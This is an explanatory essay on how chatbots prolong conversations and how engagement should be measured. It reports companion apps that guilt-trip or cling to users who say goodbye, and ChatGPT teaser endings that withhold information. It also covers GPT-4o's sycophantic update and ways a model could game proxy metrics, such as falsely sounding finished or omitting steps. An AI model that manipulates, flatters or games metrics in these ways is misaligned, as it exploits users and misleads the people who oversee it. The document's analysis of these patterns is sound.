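The pattern could also arise if session length had no effect on anyone. Someone who had one conversation of 200 exchanges and never returned has an average of 200, while someone with 12 sessions would need 2,400 exchanges in total to match that. Averages over few sessions vary more, so a list of users with the highest averages will tend to include many who came only once or twice.

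Comparing users by motive suggests the opposite. People who treated Zo as a girlfriend averaged 40 exchanges per session and 10 sessions, while those who came mainly for games and other built-in skills averaged 7.5 exchanges and 3.3 sessions. People who liked Zo more evidently talked longer and came back more often. Brinkman and Grudin ask whether shorter conversations would keep people for longer, and say that their correlational data can't fully answer this. Answering it would require an experiment that changes the length of conversations for a random group of users. The Chai test came close to this, and found that replies which lengthened conversations also raised retention modestly.

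### When the user says goodbye

A log of a long conversation usually doesn't show whether the user wanted it to be long. It does when the conversation continues after the user says goodbye, because they had meant to spend that extra time elsewhere. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat logs, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

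They then audited six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and announced that it was leaving. The team did this 200 times per app, and two people coded the replies for emotional manipulation:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
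| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish, a wellness app, would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, pressed the user to answer a question, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion acted as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

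To measure the effect of such replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The companion answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time (seconds) | Extra messages from the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
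| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 |

The abstract's claim that these tactics raise engagement "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages. The largest increase in time was about sixfold, from 16 seconds to 98. If the user says goodbye in one conversation in eight, a hook that adds 82 seconds each time would add only about 10 seconds to the average conversation, though all of it would come after the user had said they wanted to leave.

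In the statistical analysis, curiosity explained part of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five replies. Enjoyment did not explain any of the extra messages. The team also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the user repeated that they were leaving, and many kept answering out of politeness. One participant who got the "I need you" message wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

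A second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the "one more thing" message after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. It worked equally well at both points, so it did not depend on a long prior conversation. The message made people more curious than an ordinary farewell did, but it did not make the prospect of continuing more enjoyable.

Companies might avoid these tactics if they made people leave the app for good. In the last experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The arm-grabbing message scored 74 and the "I need you" message 70, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people talking longest, scored 43. That was not significantly different from the neutral farewell, although readers did rate the message as more manipulative. It is also the tactic closest to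 the teaser endings that later appeared in ChatGPT.

The experiments measured one goodbye per paid participant, and the last experiment asked what people intended to do. Only a company with its own users could easily test whether people who see the same hook every evening learn to ignore it or come to resent the app.

### What Meta tests for

Companies seldom publish such tests, but Meta described its own in March 2026. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on the chatbots with which people talk to user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between July 2024 and April 2025 the team released eight new versions and compared each with the version it replaced in a seven-day test on random groups of users. Success meant a rise in two engagement metrics:

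- *Breadth* is how regularly people use the chatbots. For each user, it is the share of periods in the test week with any activity.
- *Depth* is how much people use the chatbots, averaged over those who used them at all during the week.

Seven of the eight versions raised both. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

Depth can mislead on its own because it leaves out people who stopped. Suppose one user sends 10 messages a week and another sends 100, an average of 55. If a new version drives the first user away, depth rises to 100 while total use falls. Breadth would show the loss, which is a good reason to report both. But neither metric measures whether people were glad to spend the extra time, and a seven-day test can't measure whether they stay for a month. In the Chai experiment, the gains in retention kept growing over the 30 days.

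Nie and colleagues predicted whether the user would continue the conversation within 10 minutes, a signal much like Chai's first label. They used this prediction, along with predicted thumbs-up reactions, to help choose examples for the model to imitate. They found signals from user behaviour too noisy to be the main reward, so their main reward came from a reward model trained on paid annotators' judgments of which reply was more engaging.

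While trying to increase use, Meta also filtered the annotators' comparisons by the difference in length between the two replies, to keep the reward model from learning to favour long ones. The corrections for length bias described earlier would not stop a chatbot with short replies from taking up a user's whole evening.

One of the eight versions failed. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on conversations from real users. That was the highest rate of any release, but depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. The training had overfitted to the reward model, and the team now tries to keep the rate below 65%.

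### Who gains from an extra message

De Freitas and colleagues argue that advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all give companies a reason to prolong use. This is clearest for advertising, because companies can show more advertisements the longer someone stays.

With a flat subscription, an extra message costs the company money to compute and brings in none unless it makes the user more likely to renew. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and a chattier assistant uses an extra $1 of computing per user. The company breaks even on next month's fee if this raises the renewal rate by 5 percentage points. If users would renew anyway because the assistant does its job, the company saves money by keeping conversations short.

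A user who reaches a monthly usage limit may pay for a higher tier, so an assistant that needs three messages for a one-message task could raise revenue. But it could also convince the user that the subscription is poor value. Wordiness directly raises the bill for customers who pay by the token, and they can compare that bill with a competitor's.

Computing costs already limit some attempts to lengthen conversations. At Chai, choosing among 16 candidate replies instead of 4 made conversations about 14% longer but quadrupled the cost of generating replies. The team stayed with 4 because of the cost and the delay.

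The farewell audit offers little evidence of a simple link between advertising and manipulative replies. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all showed advertisements, but among the five commercial apps, PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies and Chai had the lowest. Flourish sold no premium extras and gave no manipulative replies, but it was also the only wellness app and the only one organised as a public benefit corporation. Six apps are too few to separate these explanations.

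We also can't tell from the replies what anyone at the companies intended. A developer could have written an instruction to hold on to departing users, but a model might also produce a clingy goodbye because it was trained on romantic fiction or trained to predict whether the user will send another message. Chai's first label counts a reply that lets the user go as a failure, so a reward model can learn to favour replies that keep the user talking, even if nobody planned it. A company that runs live tests on engagement may then keep the result because engagement rose.

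### Laws on prolonging use

Lawmakers have begun to regulate companion chatbots, mostly by requiring reminders. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users at the same interval that the companion is not human. XiaoIce's timeout came after 30 minutes, and a session of ordinary length would end long before either reminder.

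An earlier draft of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed that provision before passing the bill. The provision would have been hard to apply, since a good language tutor also encourages more use.

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative techniques since February 2025, including deceptive ones that distort a person's behaviour, but only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A hook that holds someone for 82 seconds probably wouldn't cause that much harm, even if it works on millions of people every day.

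A narrower rule could forbid chatbots from pressuring or tempting users to stay after they have said goodbye. It would not restrict tutoring or enjoyable conversations, and a regulator could check compliance from outside the company by repeating the audit of 200 goodbyes per app. But the rule would cover only a minority of conversations, because most end without a goodbye.

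## Follow-up offers and teaser endings: the ChatGPT case

A chatbot can also invite another message in the last line of an ordinary answer, before the user says goodbye. In early 2026 people complained that ChatGPT had started ending its answers with clickbait-style teasers, and in March OpenAI announced that it was reducing them.

### Three kinds of closing line

A *clarifying question* asks for something the assistant needs to do the task well. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) shows a user asking for trajectory calculations for very long-distance archery. The model ends its reply by asking for the distance and the type of bow. Answering takes the user a few seconds and avoids a calculation for the wrong bow. Such a question is worth the user's time when the assistant would otherwise be fairly likely to guess wrong.

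A *follow-up offer* proposes related work once the answer is complete. PCWorld's *ChatGPT quietly fixed its most annoying habit* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT asking whether the user wants a 10-week meal plan for the family. The question takes about 3.5 seconds to read, and a user who wants the plan can type "yes" instead of a full request. Other users can ignore it, although the PCWorld columnist felt compelled to reply to such questions, even if only to say "No, thanks".

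A *teaser ending* hints at information the assistant has left out, so that the user will send another message to get it. In another of PCWorld's examples, ChatGPT offered to reveal "the one big NYC condo tax deduction many owners miss". Naming the deduction would probably have taken no more words than hinting at it. Instead, the user has to send a message, wait, and read a second answer to learn whether the deduction applies to them.

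Some endings mix offers and teasers. In TechRadar's *I got tired of ChatGPT trying to bait me with follow-up questions*, a journalist describes asking ChatGPT what a heart valve replacement is. After explaining it well, ChatGPT offered to cover the risks, the survival rates, what it feels like to have one, and which famous people have had valve surgery, adding "there are quite a few". The risks and survival rates are plain offers, but the added remark turns the offer to name famous patients into a teaser.

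### From "Would you like" to "If you want"

The 2025 complaints were about offers phrased as questions. In *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, posted on OpenAI's forum by November 2025, a daily user wrote that these endings made conversations feel artificial. The user assumed OpenAI wanted to encourage engagement and help beginners who might not know how to reply, and asked for a way to turn the endings off.

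ChatGPT's follow-up offers were harder to turn off than they should have been. TechRadar's *I finally got ChatGPT to stop asking 'Want me to…'* reports that neither a setting that seemed meant for this nor the instruction "Do not ask follow-up questions" worked. The instruction "You should never end a response by asking a question" did, but it also prevents the assistant from ending with a clarifying question.

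By late February 2026, ChatGPT had replaced its closing questions with teasers that began "If you want" or "If you're interested." The PCWorld columnist noticed the change when he returned to ChatGPT after some months with other chatbots, and he found the new endings easier to skip than the old questions.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March. In the launch post, it compares the model's answers to four requests with those of GPT-5.2 Instant. Six of the eight answers end by inviting a reply, and the other two are poems. Both answers to a question about baseball close with an offer that begins "If you want, I can also". The new model's offer is to explain why the off-season felt quiet, "which is actually an interesting signal about MLB's next phase". OpenAI picked these answers to advertise the model, so it apparently didn't see the endings as a fault yet.

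That changed within two weeks, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced on 16 March an update meant to improve the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant's follow-ups and reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as "If you want…", "You'll never believe…" and "I can tell you these three things that…". Many plain offers also begin with "If you want", so the update may have reduced those too.

On 5 May, GPT-5.5 Instant became the default model. According to the release notes, it "asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions", and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* adds that this applies to casual requests for advice. OpenAI didn't specify whether it meant unnecessary clarifying questions or offers phrased as questions. Cutting either would save reading time, but cutting clarifying questions could also make the model guess wrong more often.

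The release notes contain no further mention of teasers or follow-up offers from then until 30 October 2026. GPT-6 models replaced earlier models in ordinary chats in October, and OpenAI has given no figure for how often their replies end with an offer. On 9 October, OpenAI added a kind of follow-up suggestion to Codex, its programming agent. After Codex replies, a predicted next message may appear in the user's message box, where the user can accept it with the Tab key, edit it or ignore it. This saves typing without making the answer longer. The feature is in beta for subscribers to the expensive Pro plans.

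These complaints and product notes show that ChatGPT produced teasers, that some users disliked them, and that OpenAI decided to reduce them. They don't show how common the endings were, because people who weren't annoyed had little reason to write about them. Judging how well the update worked would require counts from before and after 16 March.

### Training, engagement tests or a prompt

Preference training could produce closing offers without anyone planning them. A rater comparing two answers may see an offer of more help as extra helpfulness, and never has to deal with what follows. OpenAI has had trouble with a model's manner before, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users. It withdrew the update in April 2025 and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using user feedback.

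Another explanation is that OpenAI tested several versions on users and kept one that got more messages. Selecting replies this way lengthened conversations in the Chai experiment. PCWorld and TechRadar assumed that OpenAI wanted to keep people talking. The company does experiment on response settings, and it attributed changes to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time to "ongoing experiments" on the balance between quality and speed. It also began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, which gave it a new reason to want longer conversations.

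OpenAI reduced the teasers a month before it extended advertisements to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which would be odd timing if it had chosen the teasers to sell more advertising. It had also said in August 2025 that it measured success by return visits, not session length, as 9to5Mac reported. There is no public evidence that OpenAI selected the teasers through an engagement test.

The remaining possible cause of the teasers is ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions OpenAI gives it. OpenAI adjusts ChatGPT's tone this way. For example, on 22 January 2026 it announced a "Personality System Prompt Update" for GPT-5.2 Instant. An instruction meant to make closing questions less pushy could have accidentally produced teasers.

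More than one of these explanations could be true. For example, OpenAI could have changed the prompt, found in an engagement test that users sent more messages, and kept the change for that reason.

### An audit without a system prompt

The best evidence for the prompt explanation is *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, posted in March 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. Its author asked several GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?" without a system prompt. The question often drew a teaser on the ChatGPT website, but none appeared in the 450 test runs.

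There were also none in 864 answers to general questions from AlpacaEval, spread over eight models from three companies. A judge model did flag three answers as teasers, but the author read them and disagreed. Plain follow-up offers were a different matter:

| Model | Answers | Share with a follow-up offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95 | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 135 | 6.7% |
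| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67 | 16.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42 | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33 | 18.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Chat | 126 | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 165 | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 201 | 70.6% |

On the website, the author could still get a teaser about raking on 16 March but not on 17 March. Several models also seemed to start and stop adding teasers at the same time. One edit to a shared prompt would explain this more easily than separate changes to each model's training.

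The audit was small, but it found no teasers in 450 runs of the raking question, so the true rate there is probably below 0.7%. GPT-5.3 Chat also produced none in 126 answers to general questions, which only rules out a rate above about 2.4%. Chats on the website can differ from these runs in more than the system prompt, because ChatGPT may also use saved memories, the user's own instructions and earlier messages. A cleaner test would give one model the full ChatGPT prompt, then the same prompt without the suspect sentence. OpenAI could do this easily, but an outsider would first need the prompt.

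The argument from timing is weaker. The author inferred the dates from posts on X and calls them "pretty speculative". Complaints about many models supposedly started "a few days ago", but one of the four X posts linked as examples dates from 8 February, and PCWorld's columnist noticed the new endings later that month. If these were all the same habit, it lasted at least five weeks and began before GPT-5.3 Instant existed. OpenAI's note of 16 March mentions only GPT-5.3 Instant, so the claim that several models stopped at once depends on the author's checks.

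A fast fix doesn't prove much either. About a week after releasing the flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI withdrew it by going back to an earlier version of the model.

Even if a prompt triggered the teasers, the underlying habit may have come from training. GPT-5.4 mini offered more work in 71% of its answers with no system prompt, so it must have learned to do that in training. A prompt would then only have to change the wording of an offer the model was going to make anyway. The author allows that something latent from reinforcement learning may have made the teasers easy to trigger.

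I think this combination is the most likely explanation, but OpenAI's note doesn't give a cause. If it is right, a developer can remove teasers quickly by editing a prompt, but the offers will keep appearing in every product built on the same model unless that product's developer suppresses them.

### Benchmarks of engagement hooks

Benchmarks test for this kind of behaviour more systematically. DarkBench, from 2025, found manipulative patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). DarkBench also covers flattery and human-like behaviour, so that figure doesn't measure only attempts to prolong conversations.

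*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested 26 models, including several from September 2026, on 969 opening messages. About a third of the messages came directly from real ChatGPT conversations, and the rest were rewritten from such messages. A judge model checked the replies against nine rules, one of which forbids *engagement hooks*, tactics that extend a conversation or encourage return visits beyond what the user asked for. These include cliffhangers and warmth that goes beyond the request.

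xAI's Grok 4.7 had the lowest rate of hooks, and the worst model's rate was more than 50 percentage points higher. Across all nine rules, Grok 4.7 also failed the fewest checks, at 13.8%, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. Nineteen months earlier, Grok 3 had failed 67.3%. Developers can evidently reduce such behaviour a lot, though the overall figures don't show how much of the improvement came from fewer hooks.

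In Huang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hook in 36.3% of the relevant checks, but it gave no teasers in its 33 answers in the LessWrong audit. These results are compatible because a hook is a much broader category than a teaser, and because Huang and colleagues selected casual, often personal messages that had already led at least one model to break a rule, so their rates are higher than one would expect in ordinary use. They also ran the models without a system prompt, so the hooks they found came from training.

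Hooks were hard for the judge models to score. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 19 of 20 replies. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, matched the annotators 82.5% of the time, but GPT-5.4 matched them only 57.5% of the time. When the researchers slightly reworded the user's message, the hook verdict changed in 14 of 36 comparisons, the most for any rule. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same message differently each time. Small differences between models on this rule therefore mean little, and a developer who wanted to penalize hooks in training would need a more reliable judge.

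### Do users take up the offers, and does it help them?

The public evidence on uptake is mostly anecdotal. PCWorld's columnist wrote that he accepted the new suggestions "more often than not". The TechRadar journalist asked about the celebrities with heart valve surgery and lost half an hour reading about them, though he said he didn't mind the endings too much. These accounts are consistent with earlier advertising studies, cited by De Freitas and colleagues, in which withholding information to arouse curiosity increased clicks.

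Offers can save time if users want them often enough. Suppose typing a request takes 20 seconds and accepting an offer takes 2. A 14-word offer takes 3.5 seconds to read, so it saves time on average if, at least one time in five, it replaces a request the user was about to type. The 39-word list of offers about heart valves took about 10 seconds to read, so it would have to replace such a request more than half the time.

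This calculation leaves out people who wouldn't have thought to ask. Someone facing the operation, for example, may be very glad of an offer to explain the survival rates. On the other hand, the journalist spent half an hour on celebrities, which is long enough to read about 500 short offers. The effects of accepting an offer can therefore matter far more than the time spent reading it, but neither the LessWrong audit nor *EUDAIMONIA* measured them. OpenAI could measure them by removing closing offers for a random group of users and checking whether those users got less done or simply finished sooner.

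## Which measurements can stand for time well spent

A company that removed closing offers for a random group of users would still need a number to show whether those users were better off. It can't observe time well spent directly, so it has to use a *proxy metric*, something easy to measure that stands in for what it cares about. Four invented conversations show how the usual candidates can mislead:

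- *Quick success.* Someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, gets it and leaves.
- *Useful lesson.* A student practises Spanish for 40 minutes, gives the last reply a thumbs-up and passes a test the next week.
- *Quick abandonment.* Someone asks how to fix a printer, gets advice for the wrong model and gives up.
- *Long failure.* A programmer spends 40 minutes on a bug. One reply seems to fix it and gets a thumbs-up, but the program fails again and the programmer comes back the next day.

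| Metric | Quick success | Useful lesson | Quick abandonment | Long failure | Which ones get the same score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minutes spent | 2 | 40 | 2 | 40 | Success and abandonment; lesson and failure |
| User messages | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 | Success and abandonment; lesson and failure |
| Back within a week | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Success, lesson and failure |
| Rating | None | Thumbs-up | None | Thumbs-up | Success and abandonment; lesson and failure |
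| Task completed | Yes | Yes | No | No | Success and lesson; abandonment and failure |
| Time saved, by the user's estimate | 10 min | 0 | 0 | 20 min | Lesson and abandonment |
| Quality minus cost | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | Lesson and abandonment |

No single row gives all four conversations different scores. It doesn't matter much if a metric rates the formula and the lesson equally, but other ties would steer training badly. Rewarding an assistant for minutes would favor the bug as much as the lesson, and penalizing it for minutes would favor the bad printer advice as much as the formula.

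### Minutes, turns and good abandonment

A measure in minutes includes waiting and thinking, which a word count misses. It also includes time when the user is away, and it leaves out checking done in another program. A developer can raise the number of minutes with hooks that keep people talking, and lower it with replies so unhelpful that people leave. Counting turns avoids including time away, but an assistant can lower the count by putting more into each message.

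The average of either measurement can also change when the assistant hasn't. Work fell from 51.6% of consumer ChatGPT requests to 32.2%, according to OpenAI data reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). If people chat for longer in their free time than at work, a shift like that alone would lengthen the average conversation.

Search engine operators faced the same problem earlier. They generally counted a search without a click as a failure. In 2009 Li, Huffman and Tokuda at Google pointed out that someone who searches for the time in Tokyo can read it on the results page and leave satisfied. They called this *good abandonment*. They examined searches without a click in three countries and judged that a significant share could have been good abandonment, with a higher rate on phones than on computers.

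A search log looks the same whether the user left the results page satisfied or annoyed, so researchers needed other signals. In 2016, Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues used reading times and touch gestures on phones to predict which abandoned searches had been good. A chat company could try something similar with the formula and the printer. Copying the answer would suggest success, and asking the same question again an hour later would suggest failure. Neither signal would be safe as a training reward. For example, an assistant could get users to copy more by putting everything in a box with a copy button.

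### Time-biased gain

Smucker and Clarke proposed a measure in 2012 that takes account of how long people need to find what they want. Older measures of search quality gave less credit to a useful result the lower it appeared in the list. *Time-biased gain* instead gives less credit the longer a user takes to reach it:

time-biased gain = Σ gₖ × D(T(k)), with D(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here gₖ is the value of the k-th result, T(k) is the time an average user needs to reach it, and D(t) is the share of users still searching after t seconds. The half-life, h, is the time by which half of users have stopped searching. Smucker and Clarke set it at 224 seconds.

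Suppose only the third result is useful. If the first two take 112 seconds to get through, 71% of users reach the third. If the first two are shorter and take 56 seconds, 84% reach it. A measure based on rank would score both lists equally, because the useful result is third in each.

The same formula could score a chat reply by counting useful facts instead of search results. A 150-word preamble delays the answer by 38 seconds, which reduces its value by 11% with the half-life of 224 seconds. Chat users may be less patient, and if half of them gave up within a minute, the answer would lose more than a third of its value.

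This measure takes into account where the surplus text is, which a simple length penalty does not. But it does not penalize any text after the last useful fact. A reply that names Jupiter in its first sentence and then describes the Great Red Spot would get full credit, and so would one that ends with a teaser. Someone also has to decide which facts are useful. If a judge model gives a little credit for each extra fact, an assistant can raise its score by adding more facts at the end.

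### What Facebook used instead of minutes

Facebook tried to move away from time spent, but had problems with the measure that replaced it. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially among friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. At the end of the month he told investors that changes already made, such as showing fewer viral videos, had cut use by about 50 million hours a day.

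Facebook gave points to different kinds of interaction so that its ranking system could measure how "meaningful" they were. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, a like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or plain reshare earned 5, and a significant comment earned 30. Ten significant comments could therefore count as much as 300 likes, even if the commenters were arguing.

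According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism, which drew comments and reshares. Some European parties told the company that they felt pushed into more negative campaigning. *The Washington Post* reported that Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020. Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and were as active as before.

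Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of political division, and the documents don't show how much of the anger the change caused. They do show that the metric rewarded behaviour the company didn't want, even though Facebook chose it with good intentions and gave up some of the minutes people spent on the site. The number of comments was presumably a reasonable sign of a meaningful post until people started writing posts to get comments.

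Reinforcement learning does much the same thing as the publishers who competed for points, although an assistant has no such outside competitors. It generates many kinds of reply and makes the high-scoring ones more common, and it can do this much faster than a newspaper can change its headlines.

### Return visits

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it doesn't measure success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked," the company wrote. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The same post announced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

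Return visits have an advantage over minutes because a user who loses half an hour to a useless answer adds to the minutes but may not come back, and people can switch to another assistant fairly easily. The Chai experiment also showed that one version of a chatbot can get more return visits while another gets longer conversations.

But people also return out of habit, because an AI companion has made them feel guilty, or because their problem isn't solved. In the table, the programmer with the bug comes back just as the student does. Conversely, someone who plans a wedding with an assistant and then no longer needs it counts as a lost user, even if the wedding went perfectly.

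The period over which returns are counted also matters. A person with three questions could settle them all on Monday or be drawn back to settle one a day through Wednesday. Daily returns would be higher in the second case, so an assistant could raise them by leaving things for the next day. Monthly returns would be the same in both cases, so they seem harder to inflate this way, though a developer has to wait longer for the result. It would also help to separate people who return with a new problem from those who return with the old one.

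OpenAI expects its interests to match the user's because it thinks people who get real help will want to subscribe for a long time. This is plausible for a subscription, but it means that return visits partly measure future revenue. A company that tracks them will notice when its assistant is too unhelpful to keep subscribers, but it has less reason to notice when people keep coming back for things they could by now do faster themselves.

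### Thumbs-up ratings and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up is at least a direct judgment by the user, but users give it right after reading the answer, before they have sent the email or run the code. Most people presumably don't vote, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. An assistant can also earn more thumbs-ups by agreeing with people and praising their ideas.

Something close to this happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

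Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery that could have confirmed this. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' doubts and released the model.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

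In its first, shorter explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The training and the live test both relied on what users thought of the model soon after trying it, so the test was poorly suited to catching a mistake that users' votes had helped cause.

The case doesn't show how much thumbs-up ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures on the effect of each. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment. A compliment takes only a second or two to read, but flattery wastes more time when someone spends a weekend on a business plan that the assistant should have questioned.

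OpenAI did not abandon user votes, and notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This suggests using votes mainly to detect failures. An assistant can still avoid complaints by being bland, but it is probably harder to use flattery to stop someone from complaining about a formula that doesn't work.

OpenAI promised to let qualitative doubts block a release even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for flattery. But Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warns in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) that telling a model not to flatter might teach it only to avoid obvious flattery. Similarly, a model penalized for recognisable teasers could learn to leave out a useful step instead, which would bring the user back just as reliably.

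### Task completion and time saved

OpenAI's main criterion, whether people have done what they came for, amounts to task completion. It is the only row in the table that separates the two good conversations from the two bad ones. But by this measure the printer and the bug are equal failures, though one took 38 minutes longer. Using both completion and minutes would distinguish all four conversations.

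That assumes somebody knows whether the task was completed. A program can run tests on code, but for most requests the developer has to ask the user or have a judge model read the conversation. The printer conversation ends with confident advice and no complaint, so a judge might well count it as a success. An assistant trained on these judgments could learn to sound as if it had completed a task when it hadn't. It could also learn to steer people towards smaller tasks that it can complete, such as outlining a letter instead of writing it.

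The main argument for asking users how much time they saved is that they know more than a judge does about what happened after the conversation. Their answers can account for phone calls they didn't have to make and errors they found later. But the developers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The programmer in the table makes the same mistake and gives the long failure the best score.

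An assistant could exploit this by saying that a job would normally take hours. The remark might be unnecessary if people take a long session as a sign that they have accomplished a lot. Imai and colleagues found some evidence that they do.

### Quality minus cost

Imai and colleagues combined quality and cost in one index in September 2026. Like PARADISE, it puts success and cost in standard deviations and subtracts the cost:

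productivity = z(quality) − z(cost)

Cost is the user's tokens plus half the assistant's, and z compares each session with others on the same task. A judge model scored quality using a rubric for each task. To check the judge, two of the researchers scored a sample of the results, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.68 and 0.74 in the two datasets.

The table's last row uses the same formula. Suppose the judge gives the formula and the lesson 8 points for quality and gives the other two conversations 2. In each short conversation the user writes 30 tokens and the assistant 140, for a cost of 100. In each long one they write 1,000 and 4,000, for a cost of 3,000. Every value is then exactly one standard deviation from the average:

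- Quick success: 1 − (−1) = 2
- Useful lesson: 1 − 1 = 0
- Quick abandonment: −1 − (−1) = 0
- Long failure: −1 − 1 = −2

The index correctly ranks the quick success first and the long failure last. But it doesn't distinguish a good lesson from useless printer advice, because the lesson's length cancels its quality. This happens partly because the index pools different tasks, which Imai and colleagues avoid doing. If the student's session were compared only with other language lessons and were of average length among them, its time penalty would be 0 and its score would rise to 1.

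Comparing within tasks matters because the link between cost and quality varied so much in their data. These are the rank correlations, where a positive number means that sessions with more text tended to give better results:

| Task | Correlation of cost with quality |
| --- | --- |
| Writing up related research | +0.55 |
| Travel planning | +0.27 |
| Analysing tables | −0.13 |
| Making a data visualisation | −0.48 |

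The same reward or penalty for length would therefore not suit all of these tasks. The correlations don't show that more conversation caused better summaries or worse charts. People may have talked longer when a chart was going badly.

Scoring quality alone would hide the 70-fold difference in user time between equally good travel plans, and large differences in the other tasks. Users' own ratings didn't reliably reveal these differences. Imai and colleagues checked whether, among sessions of similar quality, users rated the longer ones lower on six questions. Only general satisfaction clearly fell as time increased (a correlation of −0.24). Users' confidence in their charts rose with time (+0.41), perhaps because they had put more work into them, so a developer who rewarded confidence would also be rewarding longer sessions.

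Users' ratings also barely correlated with the judge's quality scores (−0.09 to +0.14). Imai and colleagues treat the two as measures of different things. The rubric may also have missed what some users wanted, such as a trip that suited their children. The check by two researchers can't rule this out because they used the same rubric.

The index has other weaknesses as a target. Its equal weights are a choice, and doubling the weight on quality would break the tie in the table, putting the lesson at +1 and the abandonment at −1. Imai and colleagues report that their main findings held under other weights, but a developer who trains on the index still has to pick a set of weights. The average score is also zero by construction, so it would stay at zero even if every assistant became twice as wordy. Anyone who wants to follow progress over several years therefore has to keep comparing new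 sessions with a fixed set of old ones.

A measurement can leave out failed sessions. The main analysis of three of the tasks used only the 184 sessions, out of 228, that produced a final result. The other 44 presumably include people who gave up, so a developer could improve the average by causing more people to give up. Giving those sessions the lowest quality score would fix this, though a session abandoned quickly would still score better than one abandoned after a long time.

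The most practical finding is about questions. In the highest-scoring quarter of sessions, 44% of the assistant's turns probed or redirected the user, against 27% in the lowest quarter. But both groups had about 1.8 such turns per session. The rate was higher because the sessions were shorter, and short sessions score well by definition. Productive assistants also asked their questions early, which is better evidence that questions help. Imai and colleagues say that experiments should test whether training assistants to ask early helps.

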